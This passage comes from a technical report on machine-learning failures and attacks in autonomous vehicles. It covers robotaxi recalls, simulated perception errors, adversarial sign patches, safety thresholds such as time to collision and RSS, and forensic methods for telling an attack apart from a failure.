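Here $p_k$ is the probability of future $k$ and $C_k$ is the cost of the chosen manoeuvre if that future happens. Suppose a car creeps out of a side street. Driving on has a cost of 100 if the car keeps coming and 0 if it stops, while giving way has a cost of 5 either way. If the predictor puts the probability that the car keeps coming at 10%, driving on has an expected cost of 10, so the planner gives way. At 2%, the expected cost is 2, so the planner drives on. An error of 8 percentage points in the forecast can therefore reverse the decision without any change to the planner.

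Zoox recalled software for this kind of error in 2025. According to the summary reproduced in CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025), a Zoox car could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that slowly approaches at a right angle and then stops. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), covered 270 vehicles. A wrong prediction in either direction can be dangerous. If the software predicts that the other vehicle will stop short, the planner may send the Zoox car across its path. If the software predicts that the other vehicle will clear the lane, the planner may send the Zoox car toward the space where that vehicle then stops.

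### Scenes unlike the training data

Patel and colleagues distinguish two weaknesses of ML systems. A system lacks generalisation when it reacts unpredictably to new events, and it lacks robustness when it responds inconsistently to similar inputs. The flickering labels in Tempe look like a lack of robustness. A lack of generalisation can be harder to notice because the output may be steady.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Many classification networks compute a raw score $z_i$ for each class they know and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

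$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that always add up to 1, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. Suppose a network that knows only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians receives an image of a fallen tree and computes scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into about 94%, 5% and 2%, and the perception system reports a vehicle with apparent confidence. The planner may then rely on a forecast that the tree will soon move out of the way. Developers can add a class for unknown objects or a separate test for unfamiliar images, but they have to train or tune those on examples too.

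Smoke is a difficult case because it is not a solid object but hides the objects behind it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke from a fire that nobody had yet closed off with cones. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the emergency scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. An employee guided it remotely as it reversed out. Zoox identified no injuries and no similar events, but recalled the software on all 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

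The recall came a week after the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Too few examples of smoke in the training data would explain the Zoox event well, but so would a specification that never required the car to react to smoke, or a detector that registered the smoke too late for a smooth stop.

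### Late and missing output

A large neural network can take longer to compute its output when the scene is crowded or other programs are using the same processor. The planner then works from an outdated scene. If that scene is half a second old, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 7.5 metres ahead of where the planner places it. The planner may therefore choose a trajectory that would have been safe half a second earlier but is now dangerous.

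If the ML component's failure leaves the car without a new trajectory, the car can briefly follow the previous one, but it soon needs a fallback, which is often to stop. The engineered fallback then determines where the car ends up. Stopping in the lane may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a fast road.

In 2026, at least 100 robotaxis came to a standstill in Wuhan, China. So many cars stopping together suggests a shared cause, but that could be a learned model, a faulty update, a central server or a lost data connection. Unless an investigation identifies the part that failed, the cause should be recorded as unknown, and the event should not count as an ML failure merely because the cars depend on ML.

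### A badly weighted objective

A planner with accurate information can still choose badly if its cost function balances the risks wrongly, as the altered weight in the stopped-van example showed.

Waymo's flood recall is an example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. The Next Web (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

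A simple cost function can produce exactly this behaviour. Suppose the planner penalises speed in water and also penalises any departure from the normal speed of the road:

$$J(v) = a\,v^2 + b\,(v_0 - v)^2$$

Here $v$ is the speed the planner can choose, $v_0$ is the normal speed, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest speed:

$$v^* = \frac{b}{a+b}\,v_0$$

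If the water penalty has three times the weight of the other ($a = 3b$) and $v_0$ is 40 miles per hour, the planner slows to 10. Raising $a$ lowers the speed further but never to zero, so the car always enters the water. A hard limit against entering deep water would make it stop. Waymo has not published its cost function, and its planner is certainly more complicated, but the example shows how a car can slow down for a hazard and still not slow down enough.

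As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to restrict where and when its 3,791 affected vehicles could drive. In the terms of the safety standards, this narrowed the vehicles' operational design domain (ODD). It did not change how the driving software responded to water, and engineers continued to work on a permanent fix.

The construction-zone recall involved a similar weighing of risks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone.

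According to these explanations, the error was either in perception or in the planner, which may have chosen the coned-off lane as the lesser danger even though the car had correctly detected the cones. To address both possibilities, Waymo improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All the cars able to drive without a driver, 3,871 in the recall, had the new software by 29 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries.

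The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's next filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, by AutoSpies' count. California barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo again knew of no collisions or injuries. It attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy when it filed the new recall on 19 November. The recall affected its entire driverless fleet, which had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The June update may have missed part of the original weakness, or the autumn closures may have exposed a different one.

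Waymo's record with school buses also shows how hard such repairs are to verify. Its cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then set off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo mentioned that it had designed the ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles. If that feature made the cars more likely to set off early, the fault lay in an engineered rule. Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026.

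### What the recall records blame

The form's entry for the cause of the defect is blank in all three filings on construction zones, floods and smoke, and none of them mentions an ML component. Readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect and the remedy.

| 2026 case | Where the public record places the error | Is an ML component to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, construction zones (June) | Recognition, priorities in planning, or both | Possible, but not stated |
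| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November) | Driving software, in unusual circumstances | Unknown |
| Waymo, flooded road | The response to water that the car had detected | Not stated, and detection had worked |
| Zoox, smoke | Detecting smoke and responding to it | Plausible, but not stated |
| Wuhan stoppage | Not established | Unknown |

Secondary sources can make the attribution look firmer. The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news and publishes machine-written summaries. The summary in OECD's *Zoox Recalls Self-Driving Cars After Smoke Detection Failure at Emergency Scene* (2026) attributes the recall to a malfunction of the AI system's perception and response. The OECD entry on the June recall is titled *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026). Both labels are reasonable if "AI system" means the whole ADS. But a researcher who used them to count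 failures of learned components would include cases in which the companies have not said whether a learned component failed.

### Injecting errors in simulation

Field reports seldom show how much an error contributed to a crash. In a simulator, researchers can insert one error at a time and compare the results. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this with six kinds of false perception. They call these hallucinations, by analogy with the plausible but false output of language models.

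In their scenario, an autonomous car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 kilometres per hour. The car's control module predicts when a gap between them will open and adjusts the car's speed to reach the junction at that time. The team inserted each error between perception and control, so the control module functioned normally but received a false description of the scene.

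They ran 8,695 baseline simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, across 200 combinations of settings. Every run contained some ordinary sensor error. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the baseline, and how much closer the car came on average to the nearest crossing vehicle. The average distance in the baseline was 8.62 metres.

| Injected error | What the control module received | Collision odds | Reduction in minimum distance |
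|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real vehicle was absent | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | Vehicles in one sector of the view were absent | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions were rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | A nonexistent vehicle was present | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Latency | The scene was 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
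| Linear drift | All distances were wrong by the same proportion, up to 100% | 1.46 times, not statistically significant | 1.52 m |

Across all injected errors, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times the baseline. The baseline odds were about 1 to 100, so most runs with an injected error ended without a collision.

The effects depended heavily on the scenario. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. The odds rose about sixfold when the team hid or invented the first crossing vehicle, but fell to a quarter of the baseline when they did the same with the third. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that the junction's layout and the traffic's movements explain several of these patterns, so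 the six errors could rank differently on another road.

The collision results are more convincing than the distance results. In half of the settings, each run had a 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% chance of receiving an injected error that would last to the end. If the runs were spread evenly over these levels, only about 18% of them contained an error. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in all of those, the average would have dropped by about 1.6 metres (0.18 × 8.62), less than the reported 1.73 metres. Something else must therefore have differed between these runs and the baseline, unless the runs were spread very unevenly. The distance also fell by about as much at a probability of 1% as at 25%, whereas the collision odds rose with the probability, as one would expect if the errors caused the collisions. The team recommends that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

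### From simulated errors to field failures

The simulation estimates how dangerous each error is once it has happened, for one junction and one simple control module. The number of crashes on real roads also depends on how often each error happens, which the experiment did not measure. Missed vehicles had the highest collision odds in the simulation, but if a real system detects phantom objects a hundred times as often as it misses vehicles, phantom objects could cause more crashes. Field reports don't supply these error rates either, because they rarely include how far the cars drove or how many errors had no consequences.

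Real ML errors also tend to come in clusters. In the other half of the settings, the simulator injected errors at random, independently in each 14.5-millisecond cycle. Even at a probability of 50%, the chance that a vehicle disappears for ten given cycles in a row, about a seventh of a second, is only about 1 in 1,000. But a network that was not trained on a certain kind of vehicle may miss it in every image. The errors that lasted for a whole run are closer to this case, and they raised the collision odds more, to 3.86 times the baseline, compared with 2.34 times for the intermittent ones. Real conditions can also cause several errors together, whereas the experiment tested its six errors separately. Smoke, for example, may hide a firefighter, the fire engine and the edge of the road at once.

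By design, the method treats an error the same way whether it came from a broken camera, a poorly trained network or an attack, so it is useful for testing whether a planner can cope with unexplained errors. A simulation of the Zoox event could show whether the car would have stopped safely if it had detected the smoke two seconds earlier, but not why the software failed to detect it sooner.

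## When a corrupted plan becomes a safety-relevant incident

Most of the simulated crossings in which Nascimento and colleagues injected errors ended without a collision. Hardly anyone would call it an incident if a detector missed a parked car in a single image, but most people would if the same mistake lasted long enough for the car to stop just short of a pedestrian. The threshold between these cases determines which events people count and investigate.

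### Why most errors harm nobody

A brief error has little effect because the planner keeps replacing its trajectory. At 20 metres per second, a planner that runs ten times a second and brakes one cycle late adds only 2 metres to the stopping distance. Tracking software also bridges short gaps in detection.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this protection for stop signs in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed signs with patterns from published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the videos through four object detectors to measure how often each one detected the sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted detections to match the measured rates. The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, and the average over five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%.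 The car still never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The attacks worked at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row at that range would be about 1 in 120,000. The tracker therefore registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

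A high success rate against a detector is weak evidence that an attack would endanger anyone. In the stop-sign tests by Shen and colleagues, one attack hid the sign in more than 90% of images within 10 metres, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph, the lowest of five speeds. At higher speeds, the car covered those last metres before its tracker dropped the sign, which the tracker had picked up from further away. Of the 63 attacks and defences that Shen and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only 16 on a whole driving system.

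Some commercial systems keep signs in memory even longer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that they commonly store a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must keep it hidden the whole time the system could detect it. For the same reason, a single detection of a false sign might persist until the car had passed it.

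None of this guarantees safety. The attack that Wang and colleagues designed around the car's braking distance did cause violations, and if a network misses an unfamiliar object in every image, the tracker has no earlier detections to rely on.

Even a persistent error may do no damage. The radar may detect a car that the camera missed, or a collision check may reject the trajectory. In other cases the road happens to be empty, but the planner has performed as badly as it would have with someone in the way.

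### One late brake

A worked example makes it easier to compare thresholds. A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary car 70 metres ahead. It takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the planner holds its speed for an extra time $\delta$ before braking, the stopping distance is

$$d = v(\rho + \delta) + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\rho$ the response time and $b$ the braking. With no extra delay, the car travels 10 metres while responding and 33.3 metres while braking, so it stops after 43.3 metres with 26.7 metres to spare.

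If the planner holds its speed for 1.0 second longer, the car stops after 63.3 metres, 6.7 metres short of the stationary car. If it holds its speed for 1.5 seconds longer, only 30 metres remain when braking begins, and the car hits the other one at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 30} \approx 6.3 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 23 km/h. The longest delay that avoids a collision is 26.7 / 20 = 1.33 seconds.

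These results do not depend on what caused the delay. Malware could make the stationary car seem to leave the lane for 1.5 seconds, or a poorly trained network could take 1.5 seconds longer to recognise an unusual vehicle. Either way, the autonomous vehicle follows the same path and crashes at the same speed. A threshold based on motion can therefore apply to an event before anyone knows whether there was an attacker.

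### Deviation and time to collision

The lowest possible threshold is any deviation from the correct plan. Both late versions cross it, as would a delay of a tenth of a second. To apply this threshold, someone has to decide what the correct plan was. Engineers can correct the scene in the log and rerun the planner, but if the planner itself is faulty, they need another reference. Two good planners may also produce plans that brake for the same car at different times.

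Time to collision avoids this problem because it uses only the real movements of the vehicles. At the start of the example it is 70 / 20 = 3.5 seconds. During braking, both the gap and the speed shrink, and the lowest value the car reaches is

$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2m}{b}}$$

where $m$ is the distance left when it stops. The minimum is 3.0 seconds if the planner brakes on time and 1.5 seconds if it brakes 1.0 second late. In the collision, it falls to zero.

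The car that stops 6.7 metres short counts as a near miss if the threshold is a time to collision of 2 seconds, but not if it is 1 second. Neither number has a special physical meaning. The same time to collision can also be much more dangerous at one speed than at another. At 20 metres per second, 1.5 seconds is a gap of 30 metres, which is too short for a car braking at 6 metres per second squared to stop. At 5 metres per second it is a gap of 7.5 metres, and the car needs only about 2 metres to stop. A car following 2 metres behind another at the same speed has no time to collision, because the gap isn't closing.

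### A safety rule with a distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) accounts for braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules of ordinary driving, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

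For a car behind another in the same lane, the safe distance allows for the worst reasonable case. The car behind might accelerate throughout its response time and then brake only moderately, while the car in front brakes hard. This gives

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where $a$ is the highest acceleration of the car behind and $b$ is the least braking it must apply. The last term is the stopping distance of the car in front, which has speed $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_f$. For a stationary car this term is zero. With $\rho$ = 0.5 seconds, $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 4 metres per second squared, the safe distance at 20 metres per second is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 metres.

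A gap below this distance is a "dangerous situation" but does not yet break the rule. The car breaks the rule if it fails to respond properly by braking at 4 metres per second squared or more from the end of the response time until the danger is over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also treats an unsafe distance as the trigger for an evasive response.

In the example, the gap drops below 68.2 metres after 0.09 seconds, even when the planner works correctly. The car has until 0.59 seconds to start braking. The correct planner starts braking at 0.5 seconds, which complies with the rule. The two late versions start braking at 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, so both break it.

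| Threshold | Brakes on time | 1.0 s late | 1.5 s late | Extra delay needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below the RSS minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Deviation from the correct plan | No | Yes | Yes | Any |
| Breach of the RSS response rule | No | Yes | Yes | More than 0.09 s |
| Time to collision below 2 s | No | Yes | Yes | More than 0.73 s |
| Collision | No | No | Yes | More than 1.33 s |

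Requiring an injury would set the threshold higher still. A collision at 23 km/h might injure the people in the two cars or only dent the bodywork, but the formal definitions of an AI incident also count property damage as harm.

The RSS result depends on the chosen parameters. If the model assumes that the car will brake at 6 metres per second squared, as the car does in the example, the safe distance falls to 48.9 metres. The car then has until 1.56 seconds to start braking, and the planner that brakes 1.0 second late no longer breaks the rule. Cautious values cover more of what could happen on the road, but they make cars drive so defensively that they hold up traffic. In the extreme case, a car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it could stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

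Investigators who apply the rule after an event must also use the real scene, not the perception system's output. They can get the true positions from another sensor, for example, or from measurements on the road.

### What safety systems prevented in OpenPilot

Whether a bad plan leads to a crash also depends on what else can brake or steer. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured this for OpenPilot, a level 2 system that controls speed and steering while a person supervises. OpenPilot is not an ADS, but it also uses a neural network to plan a path from camera images.

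The team ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In each run, the car approached slower traffic at 50 mph on a dry highway, starting 60 or 230 metres away. The team tested six traffic scenarios, such as the car ahead suddenly stopping or another car cutting in. They simulated attacks that place a printed patch on the vehicle ahead, on the road surface, or on both. Repeating each case ten times gave 360 runs for each combination of safety measures.

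The researchers altered the network's outputs directly instead of putting patches into the simulated images. Using amounts reported in earlier attack studies, they added 10 to 38 metres to the perceived distance of the vehicle ahead or changed the planned curvature by 3%. The results therefore apply to patches that work and do not measure how often a patch would work. Because the method changes only the outputs, an ML failure that produced the same errors would have given the same results.

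Emergency braking applied 90% of full braking when the time to collision fell below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, and full braking when it fell below the speed divided by 9.8. In some runs it used the same corrupted data as OpenPilot, and in others it used an independent sensor. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react. Another check limited acceleration and braking commands to a normal range.

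| Active safety measures | Accidents prevented, false distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
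| Driver, command limits and emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

Without any safety measures, every run ended in an accident. When the distance data was false, an independent sensor helped most because it gave the emergency braking system the real distance. Steering errors were harder to correct, and no combination of safety measures prevented more than 53.33% of the resulting accidents. Braking sometimes stopped the car before it left its lane, but it could not steer the car back.

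Under combined attacks, the driver prevented 69.17% of accidents when acting alone, but only 50% to 51.67% when emergency braking and command limits were also active. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had priority over the driver. That explanation seems incomplete, because in their own results the driver prevented only 38.33% with command limits and no emergency braking. The study didn't test a driver with emergency braking alone, which would have separated the two effects.

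The outcome of the same error also depended on the driver's reaction time and the road surface. A driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented 77.5% of accidents caused by false curvature, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. With a driver, command limits and emergency braking that used corrupted data, the share of accidents prevented fell from 47.27% on a normal road to 18.33% on a road with a quarter of the usual grip, roughly like ice.

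The study has limits as a guide to real crashes. It took place entirely in simulation, with a driver who followed fixed rules. It counts leaving the lane as an accident, along with collisions, so some of its accidents broke a safety rule without necessarily harming anyone. OpenPilot also had 12 accidents in 120 runs without any attack, 10 of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. One table row appears to contain a misprint, because the outcomes for the driver alone under false distance add up to only 92%, but the 40% prevention rate also appears elsewhere in the paper.

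In the braking example, this emergency system would prevent the crash if it had its own sensor. At 20 metres per second, its first threshold is 20 / 3.8 = 5.3 seconds, and the stationary car is only 3.5 seconds away at the start, so the system would brake immediately. Even if it waited until its last threshold, at a gap of 40.8 metres, and then braked at 6 metres per second squared, the car would stop 7.5 metres short. The planner's error would be exactly the same as in the 6.3-metre-per-second crash. However, the system would begin braking for a stationary car 105 metres away, long before the correct planner does, so part of its success may come from settings that would make an ordinary car brake hard too often.

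### When the car stops for no reason

The thresholds above measure how close a car comes to something ahead of it, so they don't fit a needless stop. A car that stops for a nonexistent object may have a clear road in front, and the danger often comes from traffic behind it.

Suppose that the car in the example brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a phantom object, and a human driver follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. The human takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When the human starts braking, the first car is moving 9 metres per second slower than the second, and the gap has shrunk to about 13 metres. The second car keeps closing at 9 metres per second and hits the first about 3 seconds after the first began to brake. This difference in speed is larger than in the crash caused by the late braking. If the gap had been more than 30 metres, the second car would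 have stopped in time.

Under the RSS rule, the human driver would be responsible for following too closely. That may assign blame fairly, but an incident record that relied on the rule would leave out the planner's part in the crash. OpenPilot braked less sharply when, without any attack, it slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second in 4.7 seconds as it approached another vehicle. Chen and colleagues warn that such braking could also lead to rear-end collisions in dense traffic.

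Once the car has stopped, the harm depends on where it stands and for how long. Waiting ten minutes in an empty car park wastes the passenger's time, but stopping on a railway crossing could kill them. In a narrow street, the car might hold up an ambulance, and the car's data would contain no record of the patient. Shen and colleagues note that a stuck vehicle can also cause congestion. As with the semantic denial-of-service flaws that Wan and colleagues found, the car may be stationary, undamaged and far from any other object throughout.

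To decide whether a stop is a safety-relevant incident, investigators could ask whether anything in the real scene justified it, whether the car blocked a live lane or an emergency route, and how long it stayed stopped. If another vehicle had to brake hard to avoid the autonomous car, the stop is a near miss even if the autonomous car had plenty of room ahead.

### What each threshold leaves out

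Counting only injuries is reliable but very slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. At an average of 30 mph, a million hours is about 30 million miles. An autonomous fleet with exactly that fatality rate would still have about a 37% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. A change to the planning software could also make the earlier miles a poor guide to the new version.

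Recording only injuries or collisions also makes the record depend on luck. The planner that braked 1.0 second late stopped 6.7 metres short of the stationary car. If that car had been 10 metres closer, the same delay would have caused a collision at 6.3 metres per second. The planner needs the same repair in both cases, but a record of collisions would include only the second, and a record of injuries might include neither.

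Counting every deviation as an incident would give operators too many to investigate. If a planner produces ten trajectories a second, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day produces 360 million a day. Even if only one in a million were wrong, the operator would have 360 incidents to investigate every day, nearly all of them corrected in the next planning cycle. These errors are still worth logging, mainly because a sudden rise in their rate could reveal a bad update or a new kind of roadworks sign.

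Near misses are more frequent than injuries and more serious than most deviations, but they do not predict crashes perfectly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this objection to counting how often safety drivers have to take over from a test car. Near misses probably stop predicting accidents in the rare, difficult cases, and a company can improve its figures by testing on easy roads.

Nascimento and colleagues conclude from their junction simulations that counting only collisions can also hide a shrinking safety margin. The 0.29-second delay did not significantly increase collisions, but it reduced the closest distance by 0.95 metres on average, although their distance results are weaker evidence than their collision results.

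For a car that fails to brake or yield, the best threshold for a safety-relevant incident is a near miss combined with a breach of a stated safety rule. Both are needed because near misses alone would include cases where another driver swerves in front of an autonomous car that then responds perfectly, and breaches alone would include a 0.1-second braking delay after which the car in the example still stops more than 24 metres short. Requiring both still includes the case where the planner braked 1.0 second late, at least with the more cautious RSS values. Actual harm should count whether or not the car broke a rule, and needless stops need a separate test. Operators can use this threshold to decide what to investigate, though legal reporting duties may set different ones.

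A suspected attack justifies a lower threshold, because an attacker who has delayed a car's braking by half a second on an empty road can try again when another vehicle is close ahead. The operator should therefore examine even a harmless deviation if there are signs that someone caused it on purpose.

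## Telling an attack from a failure after the event

An operator often has to classify a crash before anyone knows what caused it. The car's logs from the two roadworks crashes would look much the same, each showing an image of a sign, a misreading, and a trajectory into the closed lane. The attacker altered the sign without touching the car's computers, so investigators will find no break-in. An attacker can peel off a sticker in seconds, and a laser aimed at a camera leaves nothing behind. Dirt, low sun or an unusual sign can cause the same misreading without an attack.

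Investigators can still rule out explanations one at a time. Suppose they reach the roadworks and find an injured worker, an autonomous car in the closed lane, and a sign with a sticker on it.

### From the car's log to the whole fleet

The investigators' most urgent task is to preserve the data. They copy the logs from the car and the operator's servers, and they block automatic updates, which could overwrite the software that was driving. They photograph the sign before a road crew replaces it. For each file they calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These steps don't rule out any cause. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was copied, so an intruder could have edited the log before then. A second copy that the car transmitted during the drive makes this less likely, because the intruder would have had to change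 both.

Engineers then replay the recorded sensor data through an exact copy of the car's software. If the replay produces the same wrong trajectory, the recorded inputs and the software can explain it without a passing hardware fault. The sticker and poisoned training both remain possible causes, because the sticker is in the images and the effects of the training are in the model. If the replay produces a correct trajectory, the engineers look for something the replay did not reproduce, such as a processing delay, a memory error or interference between the camera and the planner.

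The result also depends on where the recorder takes its data. RoboTack, the malware that Jha and colleagues tested, altered the camera feed inside the car. If the recorder stored the images before they were altered, replaying them would produce a correct plan, and the difference from the plan the car followed would expose the tampering. A recorder placed after the alteration would store the altered images, so the replay would reproduce the error and the attack would look like an ordinary perception failure.

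One replay without the error is weak evidence, because some ML software gives slightly different results each time. If the error appears in 5% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of 20 replays is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 replays, the probability drops to about 5%.

The engineers find the first wrong output by comparing each stage's output with the real scene, as investigators did for the Uber and Cruise collisions. They then correct that output and rerun the later stages. If the planner avoids the closed lane once it receives the right sign, the error began in perception or in the scene, not in the planner's cost function. For an end-to-end network with no intermediate outputs, the engineers can erase the sticker from the recorded images and check whether the trajectory changes. This step shows where the error began but not whether someone caused it.

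The engineers next compare hashes of the program, model weights, settings and map with those of the official release. They should read the storage with separate equipment, since a computer under an intruder's control could report false hashes. A match rules out lasting changes made after release, but not malware that existed only in working memory. It also doesn't rule out poisoned training data, because the official release would already contain the poisoned model.

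A mismatch needs interpretation too. Suppose the weight on time-to-collision has changed from 7 to 1, as in the stopped-van example. In the usual 32-bit format for such numbers, 7 and 1 differ in nine bits, and a random memory error normally flips only one or two. A memory error is therefore unlikely, but a botched update could have written the wrong number as easily as an intruder could.

A sticker on the sign at the crash site can be weak evidence of an attack. If a quarter of the city's signs have stickers anyway, finding one raises the odds of an attack at most fourfold, even if every attacker leaves one. Investigators can learn more by driving the same model of car past the sign in similar light, with and without the sticker. If the car misreads the sign both times, the sticker was not needed for the error. If it misreads the sign only with the sticker, the sticker caused the error,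 but the test doesn't show why someone put it there. It could be an advertisement for a band, in which case the crash would count as a failure under the narrow definition of an AI security incident.

The last comparison is with the rest of the fleet. Suppose other cars passed the sign 200 times in the previous month without misreading it, which puts their true error rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If six of the next ten cars then misread it, something at the site has changed. The cars' images may show when the sticker appeared. If cars also misread clean signs of the same type in other streets, a shortage of training examples becomes the likelier explanation, although poisoning aimed at that type of sign would leave the same pattern. If only one car makes errors that the others don't, its hardware and software are worth checking.

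### What recorders have to store

Telling an attack from a failure depends on what data the car has saved. An event data recorder (EDR) briefly records how a vehicle moved around the time of a crash. The UN rules for EDRs in passenger cars and light vans, in the 2021 text on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. This protects privacy, but investigators cannot tell from the EDR alone whether the car was at the roadworks, or whether it passed before or after someone altered the sign.

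Automated vehicles need a second record because the ADS "could be the only witness" to a collision, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out. The UN's version is the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, a page on the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes it as a device or function for levels 3 to 5 that records how the driver and the system interact around a critical safety event, with particular attention to liability. The original aim was wider, as a UN framework document quoted by Doherty (2021) called for the data to help "establish the cause of any crash".

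The UN's completed DSSAD requirements belong to Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. Further guidance covers automated driving more generally. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two kinds of record:

- time-stamped events, such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the ODD, and falling back to a safe state
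- continuous data during triggering events such as collisions, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information

The working group has moved this guidance into an annex of the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. Two items were still open at a meeting before the June 2026 sessions, and the group's co-chair expected to settle them by then, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Chen and Hynd (2025) write in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the data is intended for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. The engineering association IEEE has published its own DSSAD standard, 1616.1-2023. IEEE's related work on crash recorders includes a lock on the data connector to prevent tampering, according to IEEE Spectrum.

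### Whether the records can explain the plan

With these records, investigators could establish that the ADS was driving, that it did not hand over control, and how the car moved into the closed lane, but probably not why it moved there. "Sensor information" might mean the original camera images or only a list of detected objects, and investigators could not use a list to test whether the sticker caused the misreading. The guidance summary mentions no forecasts, candidate trajectories or the scores the planner gave them, so the records might not show why the planner rejected the open lane. A near miss could leave even less evidence, because a car that stops a metre short of a worker may not trigger the continuous recording.

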